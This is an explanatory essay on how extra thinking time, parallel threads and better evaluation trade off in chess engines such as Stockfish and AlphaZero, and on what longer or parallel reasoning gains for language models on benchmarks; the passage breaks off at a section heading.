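Eight threads gained 179 Elo points, 82% of what a single thread gained from eight times the thinking time. Those three doublings of time gained an average of 73 points each. At that rate, a single thread would need about two and a half doublings, or 5.5 times the time, to gain 179 points. The first doublings gain more than the later ones, so it would probably need closer to five times. In faster games, a single thread with eight times as long beat eight threads by 66 points.

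Threads recover most of the gain because a game tree has many branches that different threads can explore. Stockfish's threads all search the same position and store their results in a shared table, so when one thread reaches a position that another has already examined, it can look up the result. Some work is still duplicated, because two threads may examine the same position before either has stored a result. Threads also miss some chances to prune branches, because the results they need aren't ready yet.

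*Elo gain by core doubling*, by fastgm, tested Stockfish 11 with larger numbers of threads on a 64-core processor. Successive doublings from one thread to 64 added 91, 81, 66, 49, 46 and 47 Elo points, or 380 in total. Going from 64 threads to 128 added only 14, but two threads then had to share each core, and the number of positions searched per second rose by only about half.

Extra time also brings diminishing returns, so the falling gains don't necessarily mean that the threads were getting in each other's way. In *SMP SF Formula* (2021), a copy of Stockfish 14.1 with 60 threads won six games against a copy with one thread and drew the other 60. That is a lead of only about 30 Elo points, but it is the largest possible with so many draws. Kaufman suggested a better test in the same discussion, playing eight threads against one thread given five times as much time. If the result is close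 to 50%, the threads are working about as well as expected, however small the Elo gains have become.

Stockfish's developers made a comparison of this kind by limiting the number of positions searched instead of the time, and measuring how many more positions a search with several threads needed to match a search with one. In the longest games they tested, 64 threads needed about twice as many, so they were equivalent to one thread running about 32 times as fast. The inefficiency was smaller in longer games, and even the longest would have lasted only a few seconds on 64 threads. The developers estimated that more than 300 threads could be at least 80% efficient in championship games, though they called this extrapolation a leap of faith.

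Speed helps in chess mostly because it lets a player examine more positions, whether one after another or in parallel. An engine still benefits more from a faster processor than from an equivalent number of slow ones, but at 64 threads the difference is about a factor of two, and probably less in long games.

### People with less time

Human players also have separate ratings for fast and slow games, but each rating measures success only against opponents under the same time limit, so we can learn little about the value of time by comparing them. Regan's *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (2012) avoids this problem by judging the quality of moves instead of results. *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* explains that the model measures how often a player chooses an engine's top-ranked move and how much worse the player's other choices are, then converts these measures to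 the scale of the international chess federation, FIDE. *pandemic lag* (2021) reports that FIDE ratings have stayed stable when measured this way, which makes them a reasonable yardstick.

In *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search* (2003), Chabris and Hearst used a chess engine to find blunders by 23 grandmasters who had played both classical games, which allow several minutes per move, and rapid games, which allow well under a minute. The grandmasters made more and larger blunders in rapid games. They played rapid games about as well blindfold, without seeing the board, as they did when they could see it. Losing time therefore hurt them more than having to keep the position in their heads, presumably because they had less chance to look ahead.

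Still, strong players keep much of their advantage when they have very little time. In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (2004), Burns studied blitz chess tournaments, in which each player has about five minutes for the whole game. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in players' overall ratings, even though players had less than 5% of the usual time. Burns concluded that fast processes such as recognising familiar patterns explain much of the difference between players. The 81% measures how closely blitz results match differences in rating, not how well people play at blitz. If every player became exactly 300 points weaker at blitz, the ranking would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect.

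*Hunting for Context in 336 Million Blitz Moves* found that players rated 800 to 899 lost an average of 0.86 pawns' worth of advantage per move, while players rated 2800 to 2899 lost 0.29. About a quarter of the lower-rated group's moves lost at least a pawn's worth, compared with 7% of the higher-rated group's. But players at every level played much worse when they had less than 30 seconds left, so even the best players need thinking time as well as recognition.

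Lc0 gives some idea of how well a program can play by recognition alone. In *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, it was rated above 2200, about the level of a human master, when it examined only one node per move and so could not look ahead. With 100 nodes per move it reached about 3000, stronger than any human, a gain of roughly 120 points per doubling. A small amount of search adds a lot of strength when a player can already recognize which moves deserve attention.

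The value of a doubling is harder to estimate for people. By one rule of thumb, masters who play many opponents at once perform about 400 rating points below their usual level, with perhaps 1/32 of their usual time per move. That is five halvings of thinking time and a loss of about 80 points per halving, similar to the figures for engines in the middle of the table. But these masters also have to walk from board to board and remember many games, so some of the loss may have other causes.

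Correspondence chess gives players days for each move, but it doesn't isolate the effect of longer thinking because players also have other aids. Before computers, they could consult books, take notes and move the pieces around on a board. Today the main international federation allows them to use engines, and most games at the top level are draws.

If a grandmaster rated 2700 gained 80 points per doubling, thinking ten times as fast would add about 265 points, enough to score 82% against their normal self. To reach 3500, roughly where Stockfish 13 levels off on a scale tied to human ratings, they would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times their normal speed. This assumes the gains never shrink, but they shrank for almost every engine, so the true figure would probably be much higher.

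## Faster search against better evaluation in game programs

Chess engines also get stronger when programmers improve how the engines judge positions and choose which lines to search. Testers can compare this kind of improvement with a speedup by measuring how much more time an older engine needs to score 50% against a newer one. In the Stockfish developers' matches, Stockfish 14 (2021) needed about 6 times as long as Stockfish 17 (2024) when the newer engine had 10 seconds per game, and about 16 times as long when the newer engine had a minute.

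### Why catching up costs more in longer games

From unbalanced openings, Stockfish 17's lead at equal time was almost the same in both cases, 165 points in the short games and 164 in the longer ones. But each doubling of time was worth about 61 points to Stockfish 14 in the short games and only about 40 in the longer ones. An engine that trails by D points and gains g points per doubling needs

time multiple = 2^(D/g)

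This gives a multiple of about 6.5 for the short games and 17 for the longer ones. In the developers' longest match, Stockfish 14 had eight times as long and still trailed by 46 points, so any multiple above eight is partly extrapolated. The multiple is also very sensitive to g, the number of points a doubling is worth. With the same lead, it would be about 300 if g were 20 and about 86,000 if g were 10.

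Ordinary ratings can hide this, because longer games produce more draws. From balanced openings, Stockfish 17's lead over Stockfish 14 shrank from 108 rating points in the short games to 72 in the longer ones. But the time Stockfish 14 needed to match Stockfish 17 rose from about 5 times its opponent's to about 15 times. The time multiple is the better guide, because draws can shrink a lead but can't reverse it.

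Newer engines also examine fewer positions to reach a given depth, and the reduction grows with depth, as it does with alpha-beta pruning. In one search from the starting position, Stockfish 10 examined about 7 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach a nominal depth of 20 levels, 21 times as many to reach 30, and 338 times as many to reach 49. These depths aren't fully comparable, because newer versions skip more moves.

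Speed can therefore substitute for better methods in chess, but the speed-up needed grows with the standard of play. A sixfold speed-up is fairly easy to achieve. If the required multiple keeps growing with thinking time, no practical speed-up would let Stockfish 14 match Stockfish 17 in very long games.

### Old engines and new computers

A newer engine may be better at any speed, or it may only be better at using speeds that earlier programmers never had. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wanted to know how much each contributes, because he was interested in how quickly software would improve if AI did much of the research. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), he proposed two matches:

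- Run the old engine on its original hardware, and find how little computing power the new engine needs to beat it.
- Run the new engine on modern hardware, and find how much computing power the old engine needs to keep up.

In Christiano's example, the new engine might win on old hardware with 1% of the computing power, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the power of the new hardware to compete. The new software would then be 100 times better at the old standard of play, and the rest of the gap would come from the new engine being better suited to bigger computers.

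Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong who ran the Stockfish 8 experiment described earlier, used its results to estimate how well a modern engine would play on old computers. A 2021 desktop processor examined about 71 million positions a second, and a 1995 Pentium about 6,200. By this estimate, Stockfish 8 would have been rated about 3000 on an ordinary PC from 1997, when IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. On a PC from 1994, it would have played at about Kasparov's level. Comparisons between engine and human ratings are rough, but the gap between a PC and a supercomputer is large enough to show that better software can make up for much slower hardware.

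The same measurements suggest that Stockfish 8 could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computing power that the winner, Fritz, used. Hardware has improved by a factor of well over 1,000 since then, so faster computers mattered more than better software for reaching the standard of 1995. Software probably mattered more for reaching the standard of 2015, because old engines' gains from extra computing power level off before they reach it.

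Testing old engines on modern hardware is harder. In Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 of its games against Stockfish 14, which shows that the gap is very large but not how large. Stockfish 3 (2013) gave a more useful result, because it could match Stockfish 13 (2021) when given about 32 times as much computing power.

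Good desktop processors became about 8 times faster between those two releases, and Stockfish 3 gained 189 points when given that much more computing power. This was half of the gap between the two versions on a public rating list, or 30% of the wider gap in Stockfish's self-play tests. Hippke therefore credited hardware with 30 to 50% of the progress and software with the rest. Hardware's share is similar when measured in doublings of computing power, at three-eighths, because faster processors supplied three doublings and better software was worth another five. Hippke's games lasted 30 seconds or less, and software's share would probably be larger in longer games.

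In November 2025, a forum user gave Stockfish 1.9.1 (2011) two hours to play a game against Stockfish 17.1, which had one minute. The older engine lost despite having 120 times as long. One game is weak evidence, especially as the losing engine later found a better move at what seems to have been the turning point. Still, the result is unsurprising, because the two versions are about 500 rating points apart and each doubling of thinking time adds less than the one before.

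Neural networks make it harder to separate the contributions of hardware and software. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that KataGo, a program for the board game Go, plays at the level of a strong amateur on a single processor core when it considers only one continuation per move. Older Go programs couldn't reach that level even on large computing clusters. But training KataGo's network took modern hardware, so faster computers made the better evaluation possible.

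### What neural networks changed

An engine's evaluation is the score it gives a position without searching further. Until 2020, Stockfish calculated this score with formulas that experts wrote by hand for features such as material and king safety. In August 2020, its developers added an efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE. A typical move changes only a small part of the network's input, so the engine can update its previous calculation instead of starting again. When the developers turned off this shortcut in a later version, Stockfish examined 46% fewer positions per second and lost about 68 points.

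Even with the shortcut, the network was slower than the formulas. Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new engine examined about half as many positions per second. The chess website Lichess found that examining 2.25 million positions with the network took about as long as examining 4 million without it. Yet in the tests described in Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network added about 90 Elo points at equal time. Halving Stockfish 11's time in self-play weakened it by about the same amount, so if both versions had examined the same number of positions, the one with the network would probably have led by 170 points or more.

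Stockfish's developers removed the last of its handwritten evaluation in version 16.1, released in 2024. Better evaluation had also made tables of solved endgames less useful. They added about 16 rating points to Stockfish 11, but only 3 to Stockfish 15.

In late 2025 the developers gave up more speed for a network with extra inputs describing threats between pieces. Pohl reports in *Stockfish TI is coming* that this network had previously weakened the engine in short games because it was so slow, and that its advantage grew with longer thinking times. This makes sense if each doubling of speed is worth less in longer games, because the engine then loses less by running slower. The new network became part of Stockfish 18. Stockfish 19, the latest version, gains up to another 44 points.

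AlphaZero traded much more search speed for better evaluation. This DeepMind program learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. To look ahead, it runs simulations that each follow a line of moves from the current position until they reach one it hasn't yet evaluated. Its neural network then estimates who will win from there and which moves look promising. Later simulations favour moves that the network rates highly, that have worked well so far, and that earlier simulations have tried less often.

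*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a 100-game chess match in which AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, a lead of about 100 Elo points.

The match doesn't show that AlphaZero did less computation than Stockfish. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised AI processors, and its network needed far more arithmetic per position. Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions, which was small for 64 threads searching for a minute per move. Silver and colleagues also found that AlphaZero gained more than Stockfish from extra thinking time. A network that evaluates positions well can make speed more valuable, because the program wastes fewer steps on poor moves.

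Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) is based on AlphaZero's design. Stockfish now usually beats it in long matches. The forum discussion *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026) reports that Leela lost six consecutive finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship to Stockfish, scoring between 41½ and 48 points out of 100. In the 2026 season it missed the final, where Stockfish beat Reckless 59 to 41. Leela scored 50% against Stockfish in that season's league, but over only a few games.

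The most successful approach today combines a small, quick network with a very fast search. Stockfish 18, which uses this approach, can examine more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. Its victories over Leela can't be credited to speed alone, because Stockfish's developers have used Leela's slower, more careful evaluations to train its network since version 14.

### Playing without search

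Researchers can separate a network's judgement from search by making the network play without looking ahead. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero that played Go. The full program was rated 5,185 on DeepMind's scale and the network alone 3,055, so search added more than 2,000 points. But the network alone came within 100 points of the program that had searched using 176 graphics processors and beaten the European champion in 2015.

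Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer to play chess without search. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position, which produced about 15 billion estimates. The transformer learned to predict these estimates. To play, it scores each legal move and picks the one with the highest score.

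Ruoss and colleagues' largest model reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs on the site, its rating was only 2299. To explain the gap, they suggest that people resign lost positions that programs would play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may take more advantage of the model's occasional tactical mistakes.

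The model also had trouble finishing games it was winning. If one move forced checkmate in three moves and another in five, it might give both the highest possible score. Because it had no memory of its previous moves, it could then switch between plans without completing either. To work around this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move whenever the model rated all of its top five moves as almost certain to win. The rating against people therefore reflects a small amount of search.

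They also ran a tournament that included networks with and without search. The table shows the resulting Elo ratings, which aren't comparable with the Lichess ones.

| Program | Network picks a move directly | Network scores each option | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | Not tested | 2299 | Not tested |

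A search of 400 simulations added 478 rating points to AlphaZero and 440 to Leela, compared with scoring each option once. But Leela's network without search was only 52 points weaker than AlphaZero with it, so a better network could replace almost all of the benefit of AlphaZero's search. Ruoss and colleagues warn that the programs differed in training and the information they received, which makes comparisons between programs less reliable than comparisons of the same program with and without search.

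A network that plays without search still takes sequential steps, because each layer uses the results of the one before. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the total parameters constant. Models with 2 layers solved 55% of chess puzzles, compared with 81% for 16 layers and 80% for 32, though 4 layers did worse than 2. Some sequential computation therefore seems to help, but making the network narrower to add more layers eventually stops helping.

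Later research has improved these networks without adding search. *Stop Regressing* (2024) changed the transformer's training by spreading each Stockfish estimate over neighbouring values, so that a near miss counted as partly right. This closed the gap on puzzles between the transformer and AlphaZero with a 400-simulation search. Ruoss and colleagues adopted the method for their final models.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Leela's developers, adapted the transformer's design to chess. Ruoss and colleagues report that the resulting networks beat models of similar size that Ruoss's team had built, while using less computation. In chess, a fortress is a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. Searching further often doesn't help an engine recognise a fortress, because it only finds more moves that make no progress. In one example, Leela's network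 found the only move that reached a fortress and correctly judged the position to be a draw.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examined BT4, another of Leela's networks, which reaches grandmaster level by choosing moves directly in a single pass. BT4 won all five games against a human player rated above 2100, though five games against one person can't establish its level.

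### Trading training for search

Andy Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) measured how much extra training can replace search. Jones used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saving copies at different stages of training. Because an existing program can play Hex perfectly at these sizes, he could measure how far each network was from perfect play.

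On the 9×9 board, a program trained with ten times as much computation needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play at the same level, down to a minimum of one position. At that rate, a program trained with about 200 times as much computation could search one position and play as well as the original did by searching 512.

As search increased, each network's performance rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. A faster processor moves a program further along this S-shaped curve, while better training gives it a different curve.

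Jones was surprised that training could replace search with so little extra compute, since search has to find a good move in only one position while training has to improve play in all of them. But a program is trained once and has to search on every move. Extra training is therefore likely to be worthwhile for a program that plays millions of games, and extra search for one that makes a few important decisions.

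*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes a later study by Neumann and Gros that found similar returns to training computation in Connect Four and Pentago. Those returns therefore aren't unique to Hex, but the study doesn't establish that training and search trade off at the same rate in other games.

### How search improves judgement

Search also helps train the networks that can replace it. AlphaZero starts with an untrained network. The network guides a search, which usually finds better moves than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search selected and the result of the game. The improved network guides the next search, and the cycle repeats.

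Other programs learn from search less directly. Stockfish's first NNUE network learned from evaluations at moderate search depths. Stockfish 14's network learned from billions of positions that Leela and Stockfish had evaluated. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer learned from nearly 9,000 days of Stockfish's calculations, yet remained about 400 points weaker than the version of Stockfish that produced them.

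Faster computers can produce more training data, which leads to better networks, so the gains from better evaluation are not all evidence against the value of computing speed. But much of this work can run in parallel. AlphaZero used 5,000 processors to generate games, and they could play different games at the same time. The network's 700,000 training updates had to happen in order, since each started from the result of the last. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after about 300,000 updates, which took four hours. Higher serial speed would have shortened that time, but much of the computing power that improved AlphaZero's evaluation came from using many processors at once.

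### Why speed may buy less outside games

Search works well in chess partly because an engine can compute exactly what each move will do. A plan in the real world depends on a chain of predictions, any of which may be wrong. If each prediction has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that 100 predictions are all right is only 37%. At 95% per prediction, it is 0.6%. A faster planner can consider more plans, but it can't make them reliable without better predictions, which may require new observations.

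Games also provide quick and accurate feedback. AlphaZero learned from 44 million games of chess, and the computer could determine the result of each one from the rules. A faster chess program can play more of these games in the same time, but someone designing a drug can't learn whether it works in patients just by thinking faster.

Chess also avoids much of the problem of representation, because the rules define the moves and what counts as winning. Researchers often have to work out which quantities matter and what their options are before they can start searching. AlphaZero's training method worked for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but each game needed its own network. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

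In other respects, games may understate the value of speed. The best chess engines play almost perfectly, while many scientific problems leave far more room for improvement. An engine in a time-odds match also can't use its extra time to learn new methods, as a person might.

Progress in chess software may be unusual too. One commenter on Christiano's post argued that chess engines improved mostly through many small, specialised tricks, while in some other fields a single paper has cut the computation needed by many orders of magnitude. Christiano accepted that chess wasn't the most relevant example for future AI, but had chosen it for its long history and clear measures of performance. If the commenter is right, a better method could be worth far more outside chess than the factors of 6 to 50 found here, and speed would be a poorer substitute for one.

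## What longer sequential reasoning buys language models

A language model writes its reasoning one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A model that runs ten times as fast can write ten times as much reasoning by the same deadline. Experiments that vary the length of a model's reasoning therefore measure the value of speed, much as time-odds matches do in chess. Longer reasoning often raises scores in mathematics, programming and long computer tasks. It helps much less when the model has misread a picture, and it lowers accuracy on some tasks.

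Ten times the speed allows somewhat less than ten times the length of reasoning in the same time, because each new token takes more computation when there is more text before it. A model working as an agent also has to wait for its tools, such as a command line.

### How scores rise with length

Many current models have an effort setting that controls how much they write before answering. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports how a low-cost model from the Chinese company DeepSeek performed at a range of these settings. On eight reasoning benchmarks, covering competition mathematics, science, general knowledge and code, accuracy rose smoothly with effort. When the model worked as a coding agent, higher effort always made it write more, but accuracy rose unevenly, with plateaus and dips at intermediate settings.

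Extra reasoning helps most on long problems. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on increasingly large problems about which things are in front of or behind others, with two equivalent versions of each problem. At size 1,024, the model was still nearly perfect at medium and high reasoning effort, but at low effort it gave consistent answers to only 78% of the pairs. At size 2,048, in a slightly different set-up, the model at high effort solved 94% of the original versions but only 65% of the equivalent ones. It hadn't reached its output limit, so something else was limiting its performance.

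*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers the widest range of lengths. It tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token budgets 10 to 1,000 times larger than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, the budget rose from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million. Scores kept improving well beyond the usual budgets on that exam, research-level mathematics, and command-line and hacking tasks. Gains on some other benchmarks were weaker.

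Longer thought accounts for only part of these gains. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in some runs they received feedback after each submission on whether it was correct. The token counts also include text the models read, so ten times the tokens doesn't mean ten times as many sequential steps.

Returns to longer reasoning fall quickly on ordinary question sets. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found sharply diminishing returns beyond a moderate effort level in every model family it compared. The highest effort reduced accuracy for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and for GPT-5.2 on a programming benchmark. On multiple-choice questions, *ReasonLab* (2026) found one large gain from switching reasoning on, then a long plateau. But at the medium setting the models used only 7 to 20% of the tokens they were allowed, so raising the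 limit could have had little effect. A faster model that stopped at the same point would finish sooner but be no more accurate.

Difficulty can also hide the effect of length. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 solved 83.8% of trivial puzzles and 5.7% of those that are hard for people. The models tested averaged between 4,000 and 11,000 tokens of output on the easiest puzzles, and between 20,000 and 61,000 on the hardest. Hard puzzles cause both long answers and wrong ones, so this doesn't mean that writing more made the models worse. But several times as much reasoning didn't come close to making up for the extra difficulty.

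A formula from Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, helps explain why returns diminish and sometimes turn negative. Suppose a model has answered a share p of questions correctly and then reviews all its answers. It corrects a share r of the wrong ones and spoils a share d of the right ones. Its accuracy changes by

(1 − p)r − pd

which is positive only if p is less than r/(r + d). If a review corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, it helps only a model that is right less than 80% of the time.

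If those rates stay the same, repeated reviews raise a model's accuracy from 60% to 65%, then 69%, then 72%, and eventually close to 80%. Each review adds three-quarters as much as the one before. A model that started at 90% would fall toward 80%. A faster model can do more reviews before a deadline, but the limit depends on how well it can tell right answers from wrong ones.

### What training adds

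Models learn to use long reasoning largely through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), this training lengthened a model's reasoning on competitive programming problems from about 20,000 tokens to 60,000. A before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of length, because the model may also have learned better methods, such as testing a program on edge cases.

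A cleaner experiment keeps the model fixed and makes it reason for longer. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a way to do this called budget forcing. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software blocks the marker that would end it and can add the word "Wait", which encourages the model to reconsider. Accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning, and the trend continued to some extent when the software made the model go on two, four or six times. Longer reasoning therefore provides some benefit in itself, at least for a model that can already reason in writing.

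The value of longer reasoning also depends on the model. McFadyen and colleagues compared three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, using the same tools, prompts and budgets. The newer models usually did better at large budgets, solving harder tasks more reliably. They probably wasted fewer steps because their judgement was better, as with AlphaZero.

Skill at using extra steps may be partly separate from what a model knows. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a comment by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly increased capability while barely changing loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The article also describes a hypothesis from researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that models differ in how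 effectively they use extra output tokens and that this can drive benchmark scores even when loss changes little. If so, much recent progress has come from making each additional step more useful, which also makes speed more valuable.

### One long chain or many short ones

Several copies of a model can work on the same question at once, and a majority vote, a set of tests, or a model that judges the candidates can then pick an answer. Choosing between this and having one copy reason for longer is like choosing between many slow workers and one fast one.

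*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman et al., 2025) found that on some problems about whether points in a network are connected, it takes exponentially many short chains of thought to match one long one. To see how this can happen, suppose a route has 20 forks with two options each, and a model can find the right option only by working through the forks in order. A chain that stops after ten forks has to guess the other ten, and will get them all right once in 1,024 tries on average. Each additional fork it has to guess doubles the number of short chains needed.

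Results are similar for long sequences of simple steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) compared a chain of thought with a majority vote among answers given without reasoning, using the same number of tokens for each. A majority vote can't select the correct answer when few of the attempts reach it, and here it helped only slightly, far less than the chain of thought did.

Serial revision and parallel attempts gave more similar results in competitive programming. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, a single attempt of about 60,000 tokens was right about 34% of the time. With 160,000 tokens, repeated checking and revision raised accuracy to about 49%, while separate parallel attempts raised it to about 45%. A model that ran 2.7 times as fast could do the extra revision in the time of the original attempt. Parallel copies using the same number of tokens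 would therefore provide about three-quarters of the gain from speed (11 points out of 15), not far below the 82% that eight threads recovered in chess. The best results came from combining the two methods, with up to 16 rounds of revision in each of 16 parallel threads.

The evidence on science and mathematics questions is mixed. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) tested a Qwen model on GPQA Diamond with limits of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens per question. At every limit, revising one answer was 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points more accurate than voting among separate answers. But *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that, with 16,000 tokens, parallel chains were about 22% more accurate than a single chain extended by repeated prompts to keep thinking. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) also found that, for the same number of tokens, parallel attempts were much more likely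 to include a correct answer than repeated self-revision.

The disagreement probably stems largely from how researchers lengthen the chain. Making a model continue after it has finished can lead it to abandon a correct answer, whereas a structured check may find a real mistake. The model matters too. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared strategies across eight open models and four sets of problems, and no strategy was best in every case. An influential earlier paper, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), found that a mixture of revision and parallel attempts worked best on harder questions. Adjusting the mixture to each question's difficulty could beat picking the best of many parallel attempts, with as little as a quarter of the computation.

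Parallel attempts work best when the model already succeeds some of the time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, 100 attempts give it a 63% chance of solving it at least once, but if its chance per attempt is 0.01%, they give it only a 1% chance. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) explains that once the easier problems are solved, each new one often takes exponentially more parallel computation, so progress levels off within any practical budget.

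A correct attempt helps little if nobody can identify it. Yang and colleagues had five low-cost models each write three programs for each of 100 problems, then submitted one program from each set of three. Single attempts were correct in 419 of the 500 cases. Choosing the program that passed the most public examples gave 453 correct submissions, but asking the same model to judge gave only 376. Many of the judge's failures occurred because it returned no usable choice. Keeping the first available program in those cases recovered 61 correct submissions at no extra cost.

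Some tasks have no set of example cases or other easy way to check an answer. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tested agents on organising scattered information into hierarchies. Combining three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra used three times the tokens and changed the average score by at most half a point. Using the reference answers to pick the best run for each task would have added 4.5 points. McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts helped most on self-contained questions and least on tasks where the model keeps changing the same files or programs, because each new attempt has to start that work again.

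### When more reasoning doesn't help

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes a search for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. One kind was a simple counting question with distracting details. A model might be told that someone has an apple and an orange, along with an irrelevant probability about the variety of apple, and then asked how many pieces of fruit there are. A quick answer is usually right, but longer reasoning gives the model more chances to work the probability into its answer. The same models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned, so the failures depended on features the researchers had deliberately built into the tasks.

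Similar declines appear in tests that weren't designed to look for them. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a large comparison of AI agents, found that higher effort reduced accuracy in most of its runs. But effort settings are an imprecise guide to how long a model reasons, because developers implement them in different ways, from instructions in the prompt to penalties on long reasoning during training. In *InfoOrgBench*, switching Terra to high effort changed its score by −1.0 points (95% confidence interval −3.0 to +0.7), but the model wrote only 12% more, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a tenfold increase in speed.

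Questions about pictures provide clearer evidence that extra reasoning steps can't always make up for a poor representation. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture's foreground have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to get all four questions in a related family right every time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less on visual questions than on text and symbolic ones.

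Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already failed, so it exaggerates how often models make elementary mistakes. This selection doesn't readily explain why reasoning helped with some mistakes much more than with others. A likelier explanation is that a model starts reasoning from its encoding of the picture. If the encoding doesn't record which mugs are steaming, more thought about the encoding won't reveal it, though looking at the picture again in more detail might.

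Other studies of images suggest the same. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failed attempts at intuitive visual questions. Models misread something visible in 53% of them and misjudged something not directly shown, such as a hidden object or a person's motive, in 41%. In only 5% did they fail to draw the right conclusion from correct facts. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that extra computation harmed performance on tests that measure only perception.

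### Tasks that take hours

Extra time can help more on longer tasks, and for a while people used it better than AI agents did. In 2024, METR released RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering problems that both human experts and agents attempted. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours in total, spread over separate attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. A much faster agent of that generation would have stopped improving sooner and gained little from the remaining time.

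METR now summarises performance on long tasks with a "time horizon", which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined as the time people need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 and found that models were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the time horizon had been doubling every four months, and the update found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. At that rate, an hour in March 2025 would have become about 30 hours by November 2026. On work with checkable answers, people therefore probably no longer overtake agents within a working day, as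 they used to.

A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and a model may finish them much sooner, so the measure doesn't directly show the returns to longer reasoning. The rise in time horizons since 2025 also came from both better training and longer runs, so a faster version of the 2025 models would not necessarily have achieved it.

Models remain weaker where success is hard to check. In one of METR's tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, and that models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. A coding agent can run its program, see the error and try again, so extra hours bring it new information. An agent designing an evaluation must rely much more on its own judgement of whether a revision is an improvement.

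METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) directly compared the benefit of a better model with that of more working time. Participants each spent eight hours of active work making a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so the newer model had the same effect as about 1.8 times as much human working time. The pilot covered only one task, and it measured people and models working together. In chess, the equivalent multiple grew in longer games, and the same could happen with longer research projects.

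### Small models with more steps

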